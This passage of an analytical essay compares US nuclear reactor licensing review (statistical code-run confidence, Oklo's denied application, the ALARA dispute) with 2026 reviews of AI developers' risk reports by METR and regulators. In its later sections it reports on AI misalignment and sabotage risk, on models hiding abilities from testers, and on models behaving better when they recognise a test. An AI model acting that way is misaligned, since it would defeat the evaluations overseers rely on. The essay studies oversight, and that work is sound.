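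Suppose we could run the code an unlimited number of times and find the temperature that 95 per cent of the runs stay below. Any single random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below that temperature. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fall below it is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one run reaches or exceeds it is therefore

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 0.949 for 58 runs and 0.952 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of runs that gives 95 per cent confidence. If the highest of the 59 temperatures is 1,950°F, the analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of possible runs would stay at or below 1,950°F. Since 1,950°F is below the 2,200°F limit, the plant passes on that figure of merit.

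The analyst needs the same number of runs whether 4 or 40 inputs are uncertain. The method also doesn't require the results to follow a particular distribution. But the highest value can differ a lot from one set of 59 runs to the next. With 93 runs, the analyst can make the same statement using the second-highest value, which varies less between sets.

The statement holds only if the analyst decides on the number of runs in advance and accepts the result. About one set in 20 will have a maximum that is too low. An analyst who ran ten sets and reported the lowest maximum would have about a 39 per cent chance of reporting a value that is too low. A reviewer therefore needs to know about every set of runs, including those the applicant did not use.

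The 59 runs also support a statement about only one figure of merit. An analyst using the highest values of cladding temperature, oxidation and hydrogen needs 124 runs to make a joint statement about all three. Neither statement limits how bad the remaining 5 per cent of cases could be. Some might exceed the highest calculated temperature by a few degrees and others by hundreds.

The most serious gap is an error that every run shares. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well the longer it stays in the reactor, so older pellets run hotter and store more energy. In 2011 the NRC warned plant owners that some realistic models of emergency cooling did not account for this, and that the peak temperatures they calculated could therefore be too low. More runs would not have helped, because each would have contained the same error. The 95 per cent describes the spread of the model's results, so checking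 whether the model is right requires the comparison with experiments.

Similar arithmetic applies to tests of AI systems, with similar gaps. If testers make 59 independent attempts to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot and all of them fail, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of such attempts would succeed. But even at a success rate of 4 per cent, which is below that limit, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The result also applies only to the kinds of attempt that the testers sampled, and a real attacker may try something else.

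### The staff's own calculations

Section 15.0.2 lets NRC reviewers decide whether to run their own calculations to check the applicant's. The NRC suggests using these calculations to test whether a phenomenon is ranked correctly or whether the uncertainty estimate is reasonable. Sometimes a simple formula is enough. In other cases, the staff build a separate model of the plant and simulate the accident with the agency's own codes.

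An independent calculation exposed a manufacturer's error at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, though during an inspection rather than a licensing review. In January 2012 a tube in a Unit 3 steam generator began to leak radioactive water, less than a year after the owner had installed the generator. Tubes had vibrated and worn one another down. NRC inspectors compared the manufacturer's computer predictions with an independent model of the flow and found that the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had underestimated the speed of the steam and water by a factor of three to four. Faster flow makes damaging vibration more likely. Neither of the plant's two operating reactors ran again, and the owner announced their permanent closure in 2013.

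This calculation concerned normal operation, not one of the accidents in Chapter 15, and it came too late to prevent the damage. The NRC had not reviewed the full design in advance because the owner had replaced the steam generators largely under 10 CFR 50.59, which lets an owner make certain changes without prior approval. In 2014 the agency's Inspector General concluded that NRC staff had missed opportunities to find weaknesses in how the owner applied the rule.

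Disagreement between two calculations is stronger evidence of a mistake than agreement is of correctness. Many accident codes use similar equations and the same small set of experiments, so the applicant's model and the NRC's can contain the same mistake. An independent calculation is most useful when the analysts have chosen their own inputs and simplifications.

### The 2026 proposal to approve the process

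The same rule, 50.59, controls changes to the method of calculation. An owner generally needs a licence amendment to depart from a method in its safety analysis report, unless the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use.

These limits prevent a new method from hiding the effect of a change to the plant. Suppose the old method gives a peak temperature of 2,000°F, a planned change would add 80 degrees, and a new method gives results 100 degrees lower. An owner who changed the plant and the method at once would report 1,980°F, and the plant would seem safer. In 1997 the NRC staff therefore said that an owner must use the same valid method to calculate the results before and after the change.

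In July 2026 the NRC proposed a voluntary alternative, 10 CFR 50.221, under which a company would set up a programme for verification (checking that a code solves its equations correctly), validation (checking its predictions against reality) and uncertainty quantification. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a particular method, the company could change that method without an amendment if the new version met the programme's credibility criteria. The NRC would focus less on each model and more on how the company decides that a model is trustworthy.

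The amount of outside checking would depend on the model's risk, which the draft rule defines as the likelihood that the model is wrong or misleading combined with the consequences of relying on it. For a low-risk model, the company's internal quality assurance could confirm that the work was adequate. For a medium-risk model, an organisation independent of the modelling group could do so. High-risk models would still need NRC review and approval.

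The NRC argues that computers and data have improved a great deal since it wrote the present rule in 1999. Owners now need an amendment to replace an old method with a more accurate one, which discourages the change and takes up reviewers' time. The agency also points to the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models and to a standard that the aviation industry is developing. It says new types of reactor would benefit in particular, because their developers could update their models as operating data arrived without repeated full reviews.

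In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, supports the proposal as a whole but doubts this last claim. The committee thinks the approach would probably attract established suppliers, which have long operating experience and plenty of test data. Developers of advanced reactors have little of either and may find it difficult to use. The committee also says the draft guide on the new rule, DG-1468, seems to be written largely for existing plants.

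The disagreement is partly about timing. As the NRC expects, a new developer could benefit from easier updates once its first reactor had run for several years. But it would first need enough evidence that its programme could detect a bad model, and that evidence is scarce at the start.

The risk rating could also be a weak point. A company would have to estimate how likely its model is to be wrong before it knew how much outside checking the model needed, and a team that was mistaken about its model would probably rate that likelihood too low. The NRC's approval of the programme would be the main protection against this, so a reviewer would need to examine the programme's rating method at least as closely as its required tests.

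The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also wants the guide to specify which kinds of model it covers, from traditional accident codes to probabilistic risk assessments and "digital twins", which are detailed computer replicas of a plant. For advanced reactors, it suggests considering a model in the context of the design's safety margins and defence in depth. A cruder model could be acceptable for a reactor that would stay hundreds of degrees below its limits than for one that would come within 50 degrees of them, but the developer would still need enough evidence to show that the margin was real.

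## What the criteria leave to the reviewer's judgment

A reviewer can check a numerical limit against a calculation, but many of the review plan's criteria contain words the reviewer has to interpret. The accident chapter calls for a "sufficiently broad" range of events, and the section on computer models allows "suitably conservative" inputs. The plan defines neither phrase. In practice, a reviewer compares the application with those the staff have already accepted, which works less well when the plant is the first of its type.

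The reviewer must also judge claims that one event covers another, especially a claim that a single accident covers everything that could happen to the plant. To assess that claim, the reviewer needs some idea of what else could happen.

The NRC staff sometimes settle on a number for a vague phrase. The NRC has long required the doses from some accidents to be "well within" the 25 rem reference dose and those from others to be a "small fraction" of it. The staff came to read these phrases as 25 per cent and 10 per cent, which gives limits of 6.3 and 2.5 rem. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, would replace both phrases with a criterion of 10 rem. This would be simpler, but it would allow four times the dose from an accident now limited to 2.5 rem.

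The NRC makes its broadest judgment at the end, when it decides whether there is reasonable assurance of adequate protection. It relies on a sequence of checks by different people, rather than a formula, to combine hundreds of separate findings into that conclusion.

### The stages of a review

The first check can be a voluntary "readiness assessment", which the NRC offers companies at least six months before they apply, under its staff instruction *Acceptance Review Process for Early Site Permit, Design Certification, and Combined License* (2014). Reviewers read the draft application, point out gaps and learn about any unusual features.

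Once the application arrives, the staff have 60 days to decide whether to docket it, or formally accept it for review. They check that it contains everything the regulations require and has enough technical depth. Before 2014, an application needed enough information for the staff to "begin" the review. The 2014 instruction required enough to "conduct" the review, so that applicants could no longer count on filling large gaps later. It gives a baseline of 42 months to review a complete application for a design certification and 30 months for a combined licence. Executive Order 14300 calls for a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months.

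During the technical review, the staff send the applicant written requests for additional information. The answers become part of the official record, and some lead to design changes. The staff also conduct audits, reading calculations and test records that the applicant has not submitted. An audit can settle a misunderstanding in an afternoon, but if the staff want to base a finding on something they saw there, the applicant has to submit it formally so that outsiders can see the basis for the finding.

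No criterion specifies how many questions are enough, so a cautious reviewer can keep asking about a minor point and a hurried one can accept a weak answer. Managers can overrule either reviewer, but they also have to use judgment.

The staff publish their conclusions in the safety evaluation report. For a new design, they usually write a version that lists the open items, then a final version after resolving them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reads the staff's work and gives the Commission its own opinion in a public letter.

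The committee will probably see fewer cases. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported that on 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a direct final rule focusing the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The rule could save time on routine applications, but someone will have to decide what is novel before the committee has looked at it, and a well-known design can contain a hazard that reviewers haven't seen before.

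The last check is a hearing. Opponents of a licence can ask a panel of administrative judges to hear a specific objection, called a contention, if they can support it with facts or expert opinion. The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing on a construction permit even when nobody objects. In April 2026 the NRC completed a rule on how it holds these mandatory hearings, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*.

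A second rule, which the NRC completed in October, covers contested hearings. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), it creates three tracks based on an application's complexity, and the agency hopes to finish most cases in about a year. Hearings will begin soon after the judges admit a contention, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. This should shorten the process by months, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's full reasoning.

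### Chapter 19 and the safety goals

Chapter 19 of the review plan covers severe accidents and the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The reviewer checks that the PRA matches the design, includes shutdown periods and outside hazards, and uses reasonable data. The reviewer also checks whether the applicant used the results to find and fix weak points. The applicant compares its calculated risk with figures derived from the Commission's 1986 safety goals.

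The safety goals were meant to define how safe a plant should be. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by a member of the advisory committee's staff, there was no method for calculating the overall risk of a light-water reactor until the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The committee recommended numerical goals in May 1979, a few weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, and proposed a trial set in 1980.

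In the trial set, each limit on risk was a pair of numbers. A plant above the higher number would be unacceptable, and the lower number was the goal. The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. On this scale, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as about 250 accidents that kill one person each. Engineers cannot calculate whether 1.2 is the right power, because that depends on how much worse people think a single large disaster is than many small accidents. The committee called setting these rules a mainly social and political task.

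The Commission's 1986 policy set goals without an upper limit of this kind. The first numerical goal is that an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. The second is that the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of fatal cancer that people within 10 miles face from all other causes. Accidents then killed about 5 Americans in 10,000 each year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the goals limit the annual risks to about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million.

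To compare a plant with these goals directly, an analyst would have to calculate where the wind would carry the radioactivity and how quickly people would leave. The NRC therefore uses simpler measures. It substitutes core damage frequency (how often the fuel would be badly damaged) for the cancer risk, and large early release frequency (how often a large amount of radioactivity would escape before people nearby could leave) for the risk of prompt death.

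The usual figures are one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release in 100,000. For new reactors, the NRC uses one large release, early or late, in a million reactor-years and expects the containment to hold in at least nine out of ten core damage accidents. A country with 95 reactors, each only just meeting the core damage figure, could expect such an accident about once a century.

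The NRC treats these figures as goals, so a plant that misses one may still provide adequate protection, and meeting them all does not excuse a plant from complying with the regulations. The NRC does this mainly because the risk estimates are uncertain. NuScale, for example, calculated that equipment failures and operator errors during normal operation would damage the core of a module about three times in 10 billion years. When a calculated risk is that low, the accidents the analysts left out probably matter more than those they included.

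A pass mark would also give applicants a reason to adjust doubtful assumptions until the total fell below it. When the advisory committee first proposed numerical goals, it accepted that decisions would often still rest mainly on engineering judgment, and it saw the goals as yardsticks for that judgment.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC has a more detailed method for using risk figures when the owner of an operating plant wants to change its licence. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets five conditions for such a change. The change must comply with the regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption. It must also be consistent with defence in depth and leave sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the effects afterwards.

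The guide gives figures for what counts as small.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in 10 million | The staff will consider the change, normally without a detailed estimate of the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million | The staff will consider the change if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early release |
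| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in a million | The staff will not normally consider the change |

Suppose an owner wants permission to keep an emergency generator out of service for 14 days at a time instead of three. The plant's PRA gives a core damage frequency of 40 in a million per year, which the change would raise to 42. The increase is in the middle band and the total is below 1 in 10,000, so on this measure the staff can consider the request. But during those 14 days, the failure of one more generator could leave the plant without power. The reviewer might therefore ask for a portable generator or a ban on other maintenance during that time, even though the risk figure is acceptable.

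The boundaries between the bands are not sharp, and the guide's charts show them with gradual shading. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about a request near a boundary, but both would be judging it on the same five questions, which the owner would know in advance.

The NRC says it could have allowed larger increases in risk as long as plants still gave adequate protection. It allowed only small ones because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. It wants plants to operate at "a prudent margin above adequate protection".

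### NuScale's design review

NuScale submitted its design application, about 12,000 pages long, on the last day of 2016. The NRC docketed it in March 2017 and published its final safety evaluation in August 2020, about 41 months later and slightly ahead of the 42-month baseline. The rule certifying the design followed in January 2023. The company said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work developing the application. Most of this went to its own engineering and testing rather than to NRC fees.

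Much of the review plan applied because a NuScale module is a small light-water reactor with ordinary fuel. Its unusual features raised the difficult questions, such as whether the reactor could restart itself after an accident. That question led to NuScale's exemption from General Design Criterion 27.

Another issue concerned boron, the neutron absorber in the coolant. After some accidents, water would boil in the core and leave its boron behind, and the steam would condense elsewhere in the module as nearly pure water. If that water flowed back into the core all at once, the chain reaction could speed up sharply. The review plan's section on boron dilution mainly covers equipment pumping in unborated water by mistake. The advisory committee pressed the issue in early 2020, about three years into the review. NuScale added holes to an internal structure so that the water would mix. In July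 the committee advised that the plant could operate without undue risk, but it also listed matters that still needed work.

A reviewer who only compared the application with the section on boron dilution could easily have missed this problem. Finding it took people who were free to ask how the whole plant would behave, which is a reason to keep an independent committee in the process even when the criteria are detailed.

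The certification also left three issues open: the design of a shielding wall, possible leakage from a system that monitors gas in the containment, and whether the steam generator tubes could withstand unstable flow. Any company that wanted to build the plant would have to resolve them. This let the NRC approve most of a new design while acknowledging that some of it was unresolved.

Nobody has built this version. Its first customer, a group of public utilities in the western United States, cancelled its project in November 2023 after the expected cost rose. By then NuScale had applied for approval of a more powerful version with six modules. The NRC docketed that application in July 2023 and approved the design 22 months later, in May 2025. The second review took about half as long as the first, but it covered a similar plant from the same company, so it is a poor guide to how fast the staff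 could review a different new design.

### The denial of Oklo's application

In March 2020 Oklo, a California company, applied for a combined licence to build and operate the Aurora reactor in Idaho. The Aurora was to produce only 1.5 megawatts of electricity and use metal fuel. Sealed heat pipes would carry the heat away by evaporating and condensing a liquid metal. Because the reactor had no water coolant to lose, it could not have many of the review plan's standard accidents. Oklo's application was a few hundred pages long and did not follow the plan's usual structure.

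The NRC docketed Oklo's application in June 2020 but did not set a full schedule. It divided the review into two steps, the first of which was meant to settle basic questions: what the worst credible accident was, which equipment was important to safety, how Oklo would assure quality, and which regulations applied. The NRC denied the application 19 months later, on 6 January 2022, without completing the first step. The agency also charges applicants for its reviewers' time, at $288 an hour in 2021, whether or not it approves their applications.

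The main problem was Oklo's claim that the "maximum credible accident" it had chosen covered all the others because nothing worse could reasonably happen. The staff asked how Oklo had searched for other accidents and why this one was the worst. They concluded that Oklo had repeatedly failed to give substantive answers on this and on the classification of equipment. They did not find that the Aurora was unsafe, and Oklo was free to apply again.

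A reactor as small as Oklo's contains little radioactive material, which is a good argument for simpler calculations and fewer safety systems than a large plant needs. But the staff's question about how Oklo had found the worst accident applies whatever the reactor's size or coolant. The plan's poor fit helps to explain why the two sides spent so long on what the application should contain, but not why the evidence for the central claim was missing.

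The NRC also bears some of the responsibility. Its docketing check was supposed to identify applications that the staff could not review in a predictable time, but the staff accepted this one. Reviewers of AI threat models would probably also be tempted to accept an incomplete document and sort out the gaps later, since many systems would be new in some way. A short list of minimum contents would help, and it could include a description of how the developer searched for threats.

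Oklo resumed discussions with the NRC in September 2022 and later redesigned the Aurora as a much larger sodium-cooled reactor of up to 75 megawatts. In July 2025 it said the NRC had finished a readiness assessment of the first part of a new application and found no significant gaps. The following month, the Department of Energy chose Oklo for a pilot programme in which the department authorises reactors itself. Under the rule the NRC completed in October 2026, such an authorisation can support a later application for a commercial licence.

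### The dispute over "as low as is reasonably achievable"

Since the 1970s, nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material have had to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and also "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The limit for a worker is 5 rem a year. If a plant's workers receive 1 rem a year, ALARA still requires the plant to consider whether it could reasonably reduce the dose further. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing the ALARA requirement with what it calls a "graded approach to dose management".

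ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider both and to consider "determinate" limits. The agency kept a linear model because it found no accepted alternative. It also rejected a pass-or-fail limit with nothing required below it, because such a limit would need a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and scientists have not agreed that one exists. The NRC cited a 2020 analysis that concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit for workers.

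The graded approach would require specific precautions at specific doses, with stricter measures as doses came closer to the limit. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, gives two examples, both of which reinforce existing requirements. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year, and monitor the individual doses of those who might receive more than 0.5 rem.

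Below the limit, a company could also use cost to show that a further precaution was unreasonable. The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. Suppose a $100,000 shield would spare ten workers 0.2 rem each a year for five years. It would prevent 10 person-rem at $10,000 per person-rem, so the company could justify leaving it out. If the shield cost $40,000, or $4,000 per person-rem, the company would have a much weaker case.

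The NRC argues that "reasonably" has lost its meaning in practice. According to the agency, companies now feel they should use any available means to reduce a dose, however small the benefit. The amount they are willing to spend varies widely and is generally well above the NRC's own figure. The agency also says the vagueness of the duty makes uneven enforcement possible. In 2021 it defended ALARA against petitions to abolish it, arguing that the duty required only reasonable measures. It now says this description is still correct but practice has moved away from it.

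NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that designers of new reactors "are trying to hit a moving target" when they decide how much shielding to install (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that companies regulated by the NRC have made the same complaint. The agency considered clarifying the word instead of removing it, but doubted that this would settle the matter permanently.

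*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported a range of expert opinion. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the NRC, said that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. He also pointed to a related change that would raise the standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem). The public limit would remain 100 millirem, and the NRC says actual doses would be far lower. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, agreed that the ALARA duty could be hard to regulate, but had expected the NRC to clarify it. She was open to being convinced that the new approach would work as well.

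Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave an example that supports the NRC. A worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a low dose from radioactive air may work more slowly and suffer heat stress that does more harm than the radiation would have. But she was concerned that the proposal keeps the 5 rem limit for workers. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2 rem a year. The NRC had earlier declined to adopt that figure, partly because workers were already receiving less.

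Higley's point is serious because ALARA is part of the reason those doses have been low. If the NRC removes it, the case for leaving the limit at 5 rem depends more on what companies choose to do. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute said they would not let doses rise to the limits. Companies have a financial reason to keep doses down, since work in high-radiation areas is slower and more expensive. Existing plants could also keep their present programmes. Removing ALARA would probably have a larger effect at new plants, where designers decide on shielding before anyone has worked there.

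The NRC gives good reasons to think the present duty is unclear, but less evidence that the confusion is very costly. In a draft analysis, it estimates that the proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year, spread across every type of user. The guidance would still have to specify which precautions are "reasonable for the circumstances" at each dose, so more of that judgment would move from individual plants to the people who write the guidance. Companies could plan more easily, and the public could comment on the steps in draft. But an inspector would have less power to object when a plant had taken every listed step and overlooked a cheap way to reduce doses further.

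The NRC published the proposal on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. McDermott reported that in late July the NRC expected to finish the rule "in the coming months". The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees, without a public rulemaking. The NRC's version was still a proposal on 27 August, when Brumfiel (2026) covered the dispute in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*. Until a final rule takes effect, the NRC's licensees must still keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable.

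## How AI threat models are reviewed now

No regulator in the United States or the European Union has to approve an AI developer's threat model before a system goes on sale. The leading developers publish much of their analysis anyway, and by late 2026 laws in the EU and California required some of it.

The analysis appears in three types of document. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the company watches for and what it will do as its models become more capable. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the company ran on it. A risk report argues that the company's models, taken together, pose no more than a stated level of risk. Of the three, the risk report is most like a nuclear safety analysis report, because it contains an argument that an outsider can examine step by step.

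### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first risk report in October 2025 as practice for obligations it expected to have under its own safety framework. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting against its intentions in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

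The August 2026 report is much longer, at 186 pages, and covers February to July. Its main threat models are misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers. Another is that harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about will probably be small.

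Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", takes up about two pages, while the claim that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment takes up about twelve. Length is a poor measure of quality, but an NRC reviewer would examine Claim 7 early, because the strength of the other claims depends on the quality of the list of threats. Oklo's reactor application failed largely on this point.

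Anthropic also rates each threat. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes changes since the previous report. The rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its automated filters had a gap for eleven months. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the models did so well on the company's best tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

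Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers in other safety-critical industries, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases tend to defend a finished system, whereas a traditional safety case influences the design from the start.

### Capability thresholds, legal duties and acceptance criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a capability threshold for biology. A model crosses the threshold if it could give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have stronger safeguards in place. A reviewer cannot tell from the threshold whether OpenAI tested a model well enough to know if the model crosses it.

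California law requires OpenAI to publish its framework, so outsiders can read the threshold, but the same question remains open. An acceptance criterion would address it. It might require that testers first remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and that they disclose every round of testing, including those with inconvenient results.

Developers can also change their own thresholds. In the August report, Anthropic updated two of its thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reason to do this, since a threshold can turn out to be vague or impossible to test. But an AI company can make the change without outside approval, whereas an applicant to the NRC that wants a different criterion has to persuade the agency's staff.

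Anthropic now has one framework for its own policy and another for legal compliance. Nathan Calvin, of an AI safety advocacy group, criticised the legal framework as weaker and said it had no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. He also objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A reviewer who checked only the legal framework could find that Anthropic had complied with it, yet learn little about whether the company had met its own, more demanding policy.

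### What the laws and the White House accord require

Four instruments cover most of the leading developers. All of them leave the central decision, how much risk is acceptable, mainly to the company.

| Instrument | Threats to analyse | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Examination from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Four named risks, and others the company identifies | The company, using measurable tiers | Independent evaluators in most cases; the EU's AI Office receives the company's report |
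| California's SB 53 | Three legal categories of catastrophic risk | The company | Not required, but the company must describe any it used |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California's | The company | A new state office receives information and reports each year |
| White House accord | Left largely to the company | The company, through internal standards | An auditor the company hires |

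The EU chapter covers analysis in the most detail. A company that signs it must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk it must develop "appropriate" scenarios, but the company decides how many and how detailed. The company also defines risk tiers, usually by what the model can do, and must justify them. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and the company makes that determination.

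The Code is voluntary, but companies must still comply with the AI Act. A company that does not follow the Code must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which is quite close to the NRC's rule on departures from the review plan. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU regulator can therefore reject an analysis, but companies have much less guidance than nuclear applicants on what would lead it to do so.

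California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of topics, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The developer must comply with its framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

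The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition sets a threshold for how severe the harm must be but not for how likely it is, while the NRC's accident limits depend on both.

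New York came closer to setting a legal test. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred a company from releasing a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Like "adequate protection" in the Atomic Energy Act, that standard would have needed much more detailed criteria, but a reviewer could have rejected an analysis for failing to meet it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

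Federal review is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit AI models to the government 30 days before release. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

On 29 September the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signers. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'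 safety commitments*, described the accord as self-regulation, although it refers to possible future laws.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

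A company could hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards to audit against, and it would write those standards itself. The auditor could still do useful work, such as finding that the company ignores its own rules, but it would have more trouble objecting that the rules were too weak. If the six companies wrote very different standards, a clean audit would also mean different things at different companies.

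### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done more than any other outside body to review this type of document in public. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies.

In March 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model the company had released a few weeks earlier. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy and, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), answered more than two dozen questions. METR organised its assessment under headings covering whether the information was adequate, whether the analysis was rigorous, where METR disagreed, and what would reduce the risk. Like the areas of review in a section of the Standard Review Plan, these headings list what a reviewer should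 look at, but they include no criteria for passing.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests for misalignment, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR (2026) acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but no reviewer could have had it before the release.

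Anthropic's terms for METR changed a good deal during the autumn.

| METR's work | What Anthropic provided | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days of access to the model | It could review and edit METR's summary |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August report, October | The internal version of the report | It could redact any part or veto publication |
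| Review of the automated research section, November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR (2026) carried out the September evaluation without payment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic but also ran a small number of its own tests. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) ran no tests. They worked solely from the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic suggested minor changes to wording and method but did not use its right to redact or veto, and the reviewers did not alter their conclusions.

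The reviewers considered whether the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed, and whether Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

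METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion while doubting its method because METR was giving an overall opinion on whether the claim was true. That combination would probably not pass a nuclear review, because an NRC reviewer has to accept the method as well as the result. Neither side appears to have had a published standard beforehand for how much evidence would be enough, or how much doubt about the method would be too much.

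If the verdict of low risk depends on the models lacking certain abilities, a more capable model could make it out of date within months, even if Anthropic's safeguards don't change.

### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

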